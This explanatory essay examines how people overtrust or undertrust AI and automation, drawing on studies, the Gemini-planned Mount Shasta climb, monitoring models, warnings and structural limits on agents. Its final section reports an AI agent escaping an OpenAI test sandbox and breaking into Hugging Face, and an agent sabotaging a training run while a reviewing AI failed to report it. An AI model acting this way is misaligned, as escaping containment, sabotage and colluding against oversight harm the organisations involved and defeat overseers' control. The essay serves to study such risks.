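A system, its environment and its users may all change while evaluators collect data. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers 275 million miles without causing a death, using 11 versions of its software for 25 million miles each. The evaluators can pool all the miles and conclude that the death rate is no higher than for human drivers only if they assume that the updates made no difference. If they use only the latest version's miles, the rate could be 11 times the human one.

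Butler and Finelli looked at whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight control after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. They add that even more testing is needed if the failure rate varies over time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point that matters.

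The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. The benchmark is also uncertain for minor accidents, since by one estimate 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported.

Users' trust changes as they gain experience, but researchers have rarely tracked this change. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of people's trust in AI. None formally tested how well people's trust matched the system's performance, and few measured whether people relied on the AI less after it made mistakes. In one that did, reliance fell less than people's trust ratings, so an evaluator who had only the ratings would have overestimated how cautious these users had become. The review was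 small and not meant to cover the whole field, so other studies may have measured trust and reliance better.

### Overtrust that leaves no trace

Accidents produce reports, but overtrust that causes no harm usually leaves no record. Aerossurance's *Complacency* describes a team of track workers on a British railway in 2015 who walked back from their work site while trains were running, without incident. After lunch they assumed it would be safe to do so again, and had a near miss. The two walks were presumably about equally risky, but investigators would never have heard of the first without the second.

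Accident records leave out most cases of overtrust, and they can make it look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 groups of hikers plan a climb with a chatbot, and 300 of them overtrust it. If 2% of those 300 groups need rescuing, compared with 1% of the rest, rescuers will meet six groups that overtrusted the chatbot and seven that didn't. Overtrusting groups then make up 46% of those rescued but only 30% of all groups. The other 294 groups that overtrusted the chatbot get home safely, and their success may make them trust it more next time.

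Undertrust leaves even less of a record. For example, a group that ignores a chatbot's good advice and stays home will not appear in rescue statistics.

### Three hikers on Mount Shasta

In September 2026, newspapers and broadcasters reported on three novice hikers who had used Google's chatbot Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. According to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* (2026), they left their base camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route in the dark, one of them injured his knee, and they spent the night in a canyon before rangers found them.

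The hikers told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and for what to pack. The sheriff's office called this "a critical misstep" and said that Gemini's packing advice included far less food and water than they needed. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, put more of the blame on the hikers. "It wasn't terrible information," he told Jefferson Public Radio in *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). He said they had shown poor mountain sense and made bad decisions. According to Financial Express, it is unclear how much of the incident was due to the hikers and how much to Gemini.

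The hikers had planned an eight-hour ascent, and it took them sixteen. None of these reports reproduces their conversation with Gemini, so it is unclear where the eight-hour estimate came from. Gemini's advice may have been reasonable for the trip described if the hikers supplied the estimate, but its mistake was more serious if it came up with the estimate itself. It is also unclear whether Gemini mentioned the noon deadline. If it did and the hikers ignored the deadline, they trusted Gemini too little on that point.

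We can't tell from the rescue how likely the hikers thought Gemini was to be wrong, or how often its advice on such climbs is wrong. We would need to know both to show that they overtrusted it. Meyers suggested that AI may give inexperienced hikers too much confidence in their own skills, which is a different mistake from trusting the chatbot too much.

Hikers get into similar trouble without a chatbot. KOBI-TV's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta* describes three hikers who reached the summit at about 2:30 p.m. in 2020, ran short of daylight and looked up a faster way down on Google. One got separated from the others, and all three spent the night on the mountain. The report does not mention a chatbot.

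Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known beforehand. Suppose 1,000 tax filers know that the expected loss from using the assistant is $35.10, and another 1,000 think it is ten cents. If nobody sells a check of the assistant's work, and an accountant costs $60, both groups may sensibly use the assistant. About five people in each group will get a $5,000 penalty for omitted income, so we can't tell from a penalty which group someone belongs to. An accident is evidence of overtrust only if overtrust makes accidents more likely. It does in the example of the 1,000 groups of hikers, but even there most of the rescued groups had not overtrusted the chatbot.

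Meyers knew of two other incidents that year involving AI, neither of which required a rescue. One visitor had printed a very bad AI-generated map. Another was camping in a prohibited area and said ChatGPT had told her she could. If ChatGPT did tell her that, this is clearer evidence of an AI error than the rescue is, because the rules specify where people may camp. It still doesn't prove overtrust, since she may have known the answer could be wrong and not worried much about having to move her tent.

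### Checking less than an ideal monitor

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a similar objection to the idea of complacency in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. They argued that a person is complacent only if they check a system less often than an optimal monitor would. Missing a failure does not show this, because even an optimal monitor has other things to do and will miss some failures. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki warn that calling an operator complacent blames them for what may be poor system design.

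An invented example shows how much an optimal monitor can miss. An operator has several tasks, one of which is to look at a gauge now and then in case a machine has developed a fault. Let s be the number of looks per hour, c the cost of each look in lost work, λ the number of faults per hour, L the loss from a missed fault, and d the time in hours for which a fault is visible. If the looks come at random times, the chance of missing a fault is e^(−s·d), and the total cost per hour is

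c·s + λ·L·e^(−s·d)

The operator minimises this cost by looking just often enough that

share of faults missed = c / (λ·L·d)

If this is more than one, looking at the gauge is never worth the effort. Suppose a look costs 10 cents, a missed fault costs $60, and each fault is visible for six minutes.

| How often faults occur | Best number of looks per hour | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 18 | 17% |
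| Once in 40 hours | 4 | 67% |
| Less than once in 60 hours | 0 | 100% |

An operator who divides attention optimally misses a larger share of a machine's faults when the machine is more reliable. In the flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation was steadily reliable missed about two-thirds of its failures. This could have been the best use of their time rather than complacency, depending on how much the failures and the other tasks mattered.

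The experiment suggests that some participants monitored badly. If the best amount of checking depended only on the failure rate, people whose automation switched between high and low reliability should have fallen between the two groups with constant reliability. Instead they caught far more failures than either. But we can't tell from this whether they checked too much or the others checked too little.

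*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people with an optimal monitor in a flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. In this model, the best way to monitor doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the gauge example it depends almost entirely on reliability once the costs are fixed. The two models make different assumptions about costs, so an evaluator who calls someone complacent also has to defend the assumptions behind that judgment.

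The best reply to Moray and Inagaki is that a reasonable standard can be enough even if the evaluator doesn't know the exact optimum, provided the standard depends on what the person could have known and not on how things turned out. Suppose the best available evidence puts the tax assistant's expected loss somewhere between $15 and $80. The evaluator doesn't know the true risk, but can still conclude that a filer who knew this evidence and skipped the $10 check to save money made a mistake. If the range were $5 to $80, the evaluator could not conclude this, because the expected loss might be less than the cost of the check.

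Mount Shasta's noon deadline is also a standard of this kind. Rangers set it before anyone climbs, and ignoring it would have been just as unwise if everyone had got down safely. The hikers took too great a risk by ignoring it, but that doesn't show they did so because they trusted Gemini.

A reasonable standard also doesn't show why someone fell short of it. In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposes replacing the word "complacency" with two explanations. Either the person did not perceive the risk, or they perceived it correctly and were willing to take it. Only the first is overtrust. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch used her approach in its report on track workers and concluded that better risk perception might have prevented five of the ten near misses it examined. The report also lists "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in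 75% of track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005, though Aerossurance cautions that investigators may have used this as a convenient label.

### Estimating the gap as it happens

Some researchers have tried to detect overtrust while people are using a system, instead of waiting for an accident. The testbed *CRiDiT* does this by calculating a gap at each step of a conversation with a chatbot:

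Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the user's trust, based mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and partly on the user's ratings. M is an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. Both run from 0 to 1. M starts from the chatbot's score on a general knowledge test, then rises or falls when a human observer records good or bad behaviour. The testbed reports overtrust if the gap between H and M exceeds a threshold, which the testbed's designers set at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

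The designers tried it with 15 people over 144 steps. M started at 0.925, the chatbot's test score, while H started at an average of 0.66, based on people's answers to a questionnaire. All 15 people therefore began in "undertrust" before they had asked the chatbot anything, even though they said they were fairly inclined to trust it. The designers recognise that this comes from comparing two scales that may not match. They recommend basing M on the task at hand, or giving no verdict until there is enough evidence.

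In one session, the observer made the chatbot give a flawed answer, and M fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The participant's score, H, was 0.88, so the testbed recorded strong overtrust before the participant had seen the answer. H fell to 0.65 after the participant saw and rated it. The designers attribute the large gap between the two scores to how the testbed updates them.

M falls only if the observer records the failure. Suppose a lawyer notices that the chatbot has invented a legal precedent, but the observer doesn't. The lawyer's trust, H, falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while M stays at 0.925, so the testbed reports undertrust. It then displays a message saying that the system generally performs well and that the lawyer can "rely on it to improve efficiency." If the lawyer also misses the invented precedent, H and M stay close and the testbed reports calibrated trust.

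Even a failure that M includes may be too rare to affect the testbed's result. The tax assistant omits income in 0.5% of returns, so overlooking this failure raises a filer's estimate of the assistant's success rate by only 0.005. That is far below the strictest threshold of 0.06, although the failure accounts for $25 of the $35.10 risk.

Okamura and Yamada proposed another method, which Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, describe. It compares the user's estimate of the AI's chance of success with the true chance. The user overtrusts the AI if

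user's estimate of the AI's success rate > AI's true success rate

and undertrusts it if the inequality points the other way. Since nobody can observe the user's estimate directly, the method infers it from behaviour. If someone hands a task to an AI, they presumably think it will do at least as well as they would. If it would actually do worse, they must have overestimated it.

This inference works only if people know their own success rate and choose between themselves and the machine based on which is more likely to succeed. People may also hand over a task to save effort or out of habit. Ullrich and colleagues, who likewise infer overtrust from people's use of a machine, acknowledge that such use is only a proxy for trust.

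Kaneko and Yamada used the method's labels to test whether a statistical model could predict overtrust one step ahead. In one task, 194 people worked with an AI to spot potholes in drone images at 30 checkpoints, and the AI performed well at the first 15 and badly at the rest. In another, 49 people watched 22 scenes that they believed an autonomous car had filmed, and pressed the space bar when they wanted to intervene. The model's predictions were 90% accurate in the drone task and 98% in the driving task. In the drone task, it identified 72% of the cases of overtrust with no false alarms.

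These are good results, but the experimenters controlled how well the AI performed, so they knew its true success rate, the right-hand side of the inequality. In everyday use, evaluators would have to estimate that rate. The experimenters also counted a failure to intervene as overtrust if the AI was performing worse than a human. The model learned to predict this label, so even a very accurate prediction can be wrong about overtrust if the label is wrong.

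That estimate can leave out a failure mode, just as *CRiDiT*'s M can. The tax assistant gets 97.4% of returns right, assuming no return has more than one error. An evaluator who has overlooked omitted income will put the figure at 97.9%. Suppose a filer gets 97.6% right without help. If the filer hands the return to the assistant because they think it will do better, they are overtrusting it, but the evaluator will consider the choice sensible. If the filer knows about omitted income and does the return alone for that reason, the evaluator will call it undertrust.

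Live measurement could still be useful for failures that evaluators already know about and can detect, such as a car's cameras losing sight of the road in fog. It might also help them find failures they have missed. *CRiDiT* points out that when a user's trust changes and M doesn't, the cause may be something the observer failed to record. An evaluator who sees a lawyer suddenly stop accepting a chatbot's answers could ask why before concluding that the lawyer trusts it too little.

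## Whether warnings and experience of failure correct trust

If people overtrust a system because their estimate of its risk omits a failure mode, learning about that failure should make them more careful where it can occur and leave their trust unchanged elsewhere. Warnings and training can therefore test this explanation. A good remedy improves discrimination, meaning that people reject more bad answers without rejecting many more good ones. A drop in trust alone doesn't show that a remedy works, because people who start rejecting good and bad answers alike avoid some losses but give up much of the system's benefit.

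### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. It could fail by staying silent during a fault or by giving a wrong diagnosis. Participants could catch both kinds of failure by looking up readings such as tank levels, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds.

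The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid caught all ten faults for half the participants. For the other half, it missed two, and the researchers made sure they noticed. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it first missed an alarm. It later missed another alarm and misdiagnosed the last fault.

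| | Only warned | Warned and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

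Participants who had experienced missed alarms got better at catching missed alarms, but not at catching a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by their group, people who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check more readings when there was no alarm. Together, the two experiments fit the missing-failure explanation well, because people became more careful only about the function that had failed.

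Most people given only the general warning were unprepared for the first missed alarm. After that one failure, this group did almost as well as the trained group. Every participant got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

The groups were also so small that they could easily hide a moderate effect on wrong diagnoses, although the first missed alarm caught out clearly more people in one group (about 8 of 10) than in the other (2 of 11). The researchers also didn't ask participants how often they expected the aid to fail. By Laplace's rule, two misses in ten faults suggest a miss rate of 25%, and none in ten suggests 8%. The actual rate in the test was 2 in 14, or 14%, so the trained group may have caught more failures while trusting the alarm too little.

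About a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. This is compatible with the spacecraft results, in which training greatly reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it.

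It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. They found that failures affected people more strongly than trouble-free use did. But Bahner and colleagues tested people right after training, and in the cat-feeding study, a week of good performance largely erased the effect of a bad demonstration on trust.

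### Explaining why a machine makes mistakes

Knowing the cause of an error should help people predict when it will happen again. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) tested this in three studies of students looking for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

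Explaining why a system fails can therefore lead people to excuse the failure. Suppose tax filers learn that their automated assistant leaves out income because it misreads scanned forms. This gives those who type in every figure a reason to trust it more and those who upload scans a reason to trust it less. If both groups trust it more, they have taken the explanation as reassurance and ignored what it implies about their own returns. This could happen because people who thought a machine either works or is broken now see that it can work but have a known weakness. They may then stop worrying without asking how often the weakness matters.

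Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that calibrated trust requires people to know when a system is likely to succeed and how it fails. They propose teaching this in schools by having pupils use, modify and eventually build simple AI models, but they haven't tested whether this improves calibration. They also warn that efforts to explain an unsafe system can create unjustified confidence, as Dzindolet and colleagues found.

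### General disclaimers and specific warnings

The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" applies to every assistant, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose a taxpayer asks an assistant 100 tax questions. The assistant gets 10 of the 20 questions about foreign income wrong, but only 4 of the other 80. If a general disclaimer leads the taxpayer to check 20 answers at random, they will catch about 3 of the 14 errors. If a warning that the assistant is unreliable on foreign income leads them to check those 20 answers instead, they will catch 10.

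However, a specific warning could make everything it leaves out look safe. In the fault-tree experiments, people underestimated the probability of causes that weren't listed, and a list of warnings might have the same effect. The filer in this example would miss the four errors in the other answers. A good warning would therefore also state how often the assistant fails outside the named condition.

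There is little good evidence on how people respond to general disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI that had either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how strongly people said it had influenced them. But people gave an average influence rating of 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 when there was one, so the ratings can't be a good measure of influence.

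Todkar also describes a "transparency paradox", in which a disclaimer makes an AI seem honest and so increases trust. The evidence for this is a few written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. One of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) similarly saw a low-confidence label as a sign that the makers were at least trying. These remarks show that some people react this way, but not how many, or whether they check less as a result.

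### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can also warn users by saying how sure it is of each answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the wording of an answer affected how often people relied on it.

| Wording | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
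| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

People clearly notice expressions of doubt. They also treat similar phrases differently, with a gap of 40 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "quite sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences are weak evidence.

Whether this sensitivity helps depends on when the model's answers include expressions of doubt. The next table uses the figures for "I'm sure it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's", on the assumption that people would keep reacting the same way.

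| When the model says it is not sure | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 88% |
| Always | 4% | 4% |
| For 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones | 80% | 29% |

If the model expresses doubt about every answer, people avoid its mistakes only by ignoring it. In the last row, they avoid most of its mistakes and still use most of its good answers. The improvement comes entirely from the model's ability to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. This is consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's hidden confidence.

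Warren and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and co-authors found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected trust and reliance, and that the exact wording mattered a lot. Other researchers found that highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers, so at least some of the effect was a general loss of trust.

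In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. They varied whether the response was correct and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the response and the chatbot, and this effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. People need an indicator before they know whether a response is correct, so the small effect at that stage matters more than its later disappearance. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator, so the topic made them cautious without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

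Confidence indicators may do so little partly because people interpret them differently. In the interviews, some people took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

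Interviewees also said that a confident wrong answer would seriously damage their trust, and one said they would probably stop using AI. But even a perfectly calibrated model will get one in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain wrong, so people who abandon it after the first such error will be rejecting a confidence indicator that works correctly.

According to Warren and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that people who checked an AI's sources were better at judging when to rely on its answers, although they still sometimes overrelied on the AI. But merely seeing sources also made people more confident, and other research found that people often don't open the links. Similarly, the verification button in the Penn State experiment did almost nothing for people who saw it but didn't use it.

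### Planting failures on purpose

People can't learn much from real failures if they hardly ever see one. Airport screeners look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images of luggage, but most will never see a real bomb. Some airports use software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the scan of an ordinary bag and afterwards displays a message that it was a test. This practice, called threat image projection, gives screeners threats to find and lets their employer measure how often they find them.

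Planted failures can increase checking even if people know exactly how rare the real ones are. In the gauge example from the previous section, a fault occurs once in 40 hours, a look costs the operator 10 cents, and a missed fault costs $60. The operator does best by looking about four times an hour, which misses 67% of faults. Now suppose the employer adds a fake fault every ten hours on average and fines the operator $60 for missing one. Faults of both kinds together occur at a rate of 0.125 an hour instead of 0.025, so the best share to miss falls to

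0.10 / (0.125 × 60 × 0.1) = 13%

The operator now looks about 20 times an hour. If the employer never reveals which faults were planted, the operator may also conclude that the machine fails five times as often as it does, which would cause undertrust. Telling the operator after each planted fault that it was planted avoids this and still gives them a reason to look.

The 16 extra looks cost $1.60 an hour but reduce losses from missed real faults by only $0.80, from $1.00 to $0.20. The planted faults make things worse because the operator was already checking the right amount. Planting faults is worthwhile if the operator was checking too little, for example because other people bear most of the loss. If a missed fault costs $600 in total, of which the operator bears $60, the same extra looks reduce losses by $8 an hour.

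Planting failures also shows how far a clean record can be trusted. If an accounting firm plants 50 errors in draft returns and its staff find ten, they probably notice about 20% of such errors, so a clean record is weak evidence that the returns are correct. The firm has to remove every planted error before it files the returns, and staff may reject some correct entries because they suspect a test.

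Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code planted dangerous commands to measure how often people refused them, not to train people to refuse. The spacecraft experiment is closer to a test of training, and it suggests that planted failures would make people check more, but only for the kinds of failure the employer thought to plant.

### The cost of too little trust

Making people trust machines too little can also cause serious harm. Haritz and colleagues point out that people who reject a reliable system lose its benefits, and that in medicine this can harm patients.

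The tax example shows how easily a warning's harm can cancel out its benefit. Using the assistant carries an expected loss of $35.10 per return. A warning that persuades a filer to buy the $10 check saves them $25.10 on average. If the same warning scares another filer into paying an accountant $60, that filer is $24.90 worse off on average. Across both filers, the warning saves a net 20 cents. A disclaimer that scares away more filers than it persuades to buy the check does harm overall, even if every reader had been overtrusting the assistant.

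To tell whether a warning helped, researchers need to know not only whether it reduced reliance, but also how often people rejected correct answers and what they did instead of using the machine. A general warning would probably have made the people in ChatBench less accurate, because they already trusted the AI too little.

### Failures that nobody knows about

Nobody can write a warning about a failure mode that nobody has thought of, or plant an example of it. A general disclaimer does cover unknown failures, but it can't tell users where to look for them. Another approach is to limit the damage in advance by restricting what a system can do. If M is the largest loss that any failure could cause, then

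Σ L(y) · p(y) ≤ M

Limiting the possible loss also limits the expected loss, however many failure modes there are and however likely they are, because the probabilities of the outcomes can't sum to more than one. If all an AI shopping agent can misuse is a prepaid card with $200 on it, the expected loss is at most $200, and the person who gave it the card can know this without listing the ways it might waste the money.

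*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recommends limits of this kind for AI agents that run scientific computing systems. An agent should get only the permissions its task requires and test changes in a separate environment first. It should need independent approval for sensitive actions, and people should be able to undo what it does. DeBardeleben argues that such limits are especially important for AI because the threat of losing a job or going to prison can't deter it.

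The main objection to relying on such limits, which is called structural trust, is that people have to estimate the risk to decide how strict the limits should be. DeBardeleben accepts this, writing that structural trust "cannot repair a badly underestimated risk". If people underestimate the harm an agent can do, they will give it too much authority.

The limits can also fail. DeBardeleben describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI security test through a previously unknown vulnerability. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which later reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions. OpenAI had reduced the agent's refusals and instructed it to pursue advanced attacks, relying on the test environment to contain it, but that environment could fail in a way OpenAI had not foreseen.

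If q is the chance that the limit fails, and N is the largest loss that could follow, the upper bound becomes

(1 − q) · M + q · N

If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the shopping agent gets around the card's limit and causes a $5 million loss, the bound on the expected loss rises from $200 to about $700. The extra $500 comes from a possibility that the card's owner may never have considered.

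Even so, the risk is often easier to estimate with a limit, because the owner has to consider how much the agent could spend and how it might get around the card, rather than anticipate every bad purchase. But if limits make the agent ask permission for everything, it saves little time, and people may start approving its requests without reading them.

A second, independent safeguard can help when the first one fails. If each of two safeguards fails once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in 100 million uses. But if they share a weakness, they could fail together as often as once in 10,000 uses. DeBardeleben cites a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second AI, assigned to review the agent's work, shared the objection and did not report the sabotage.
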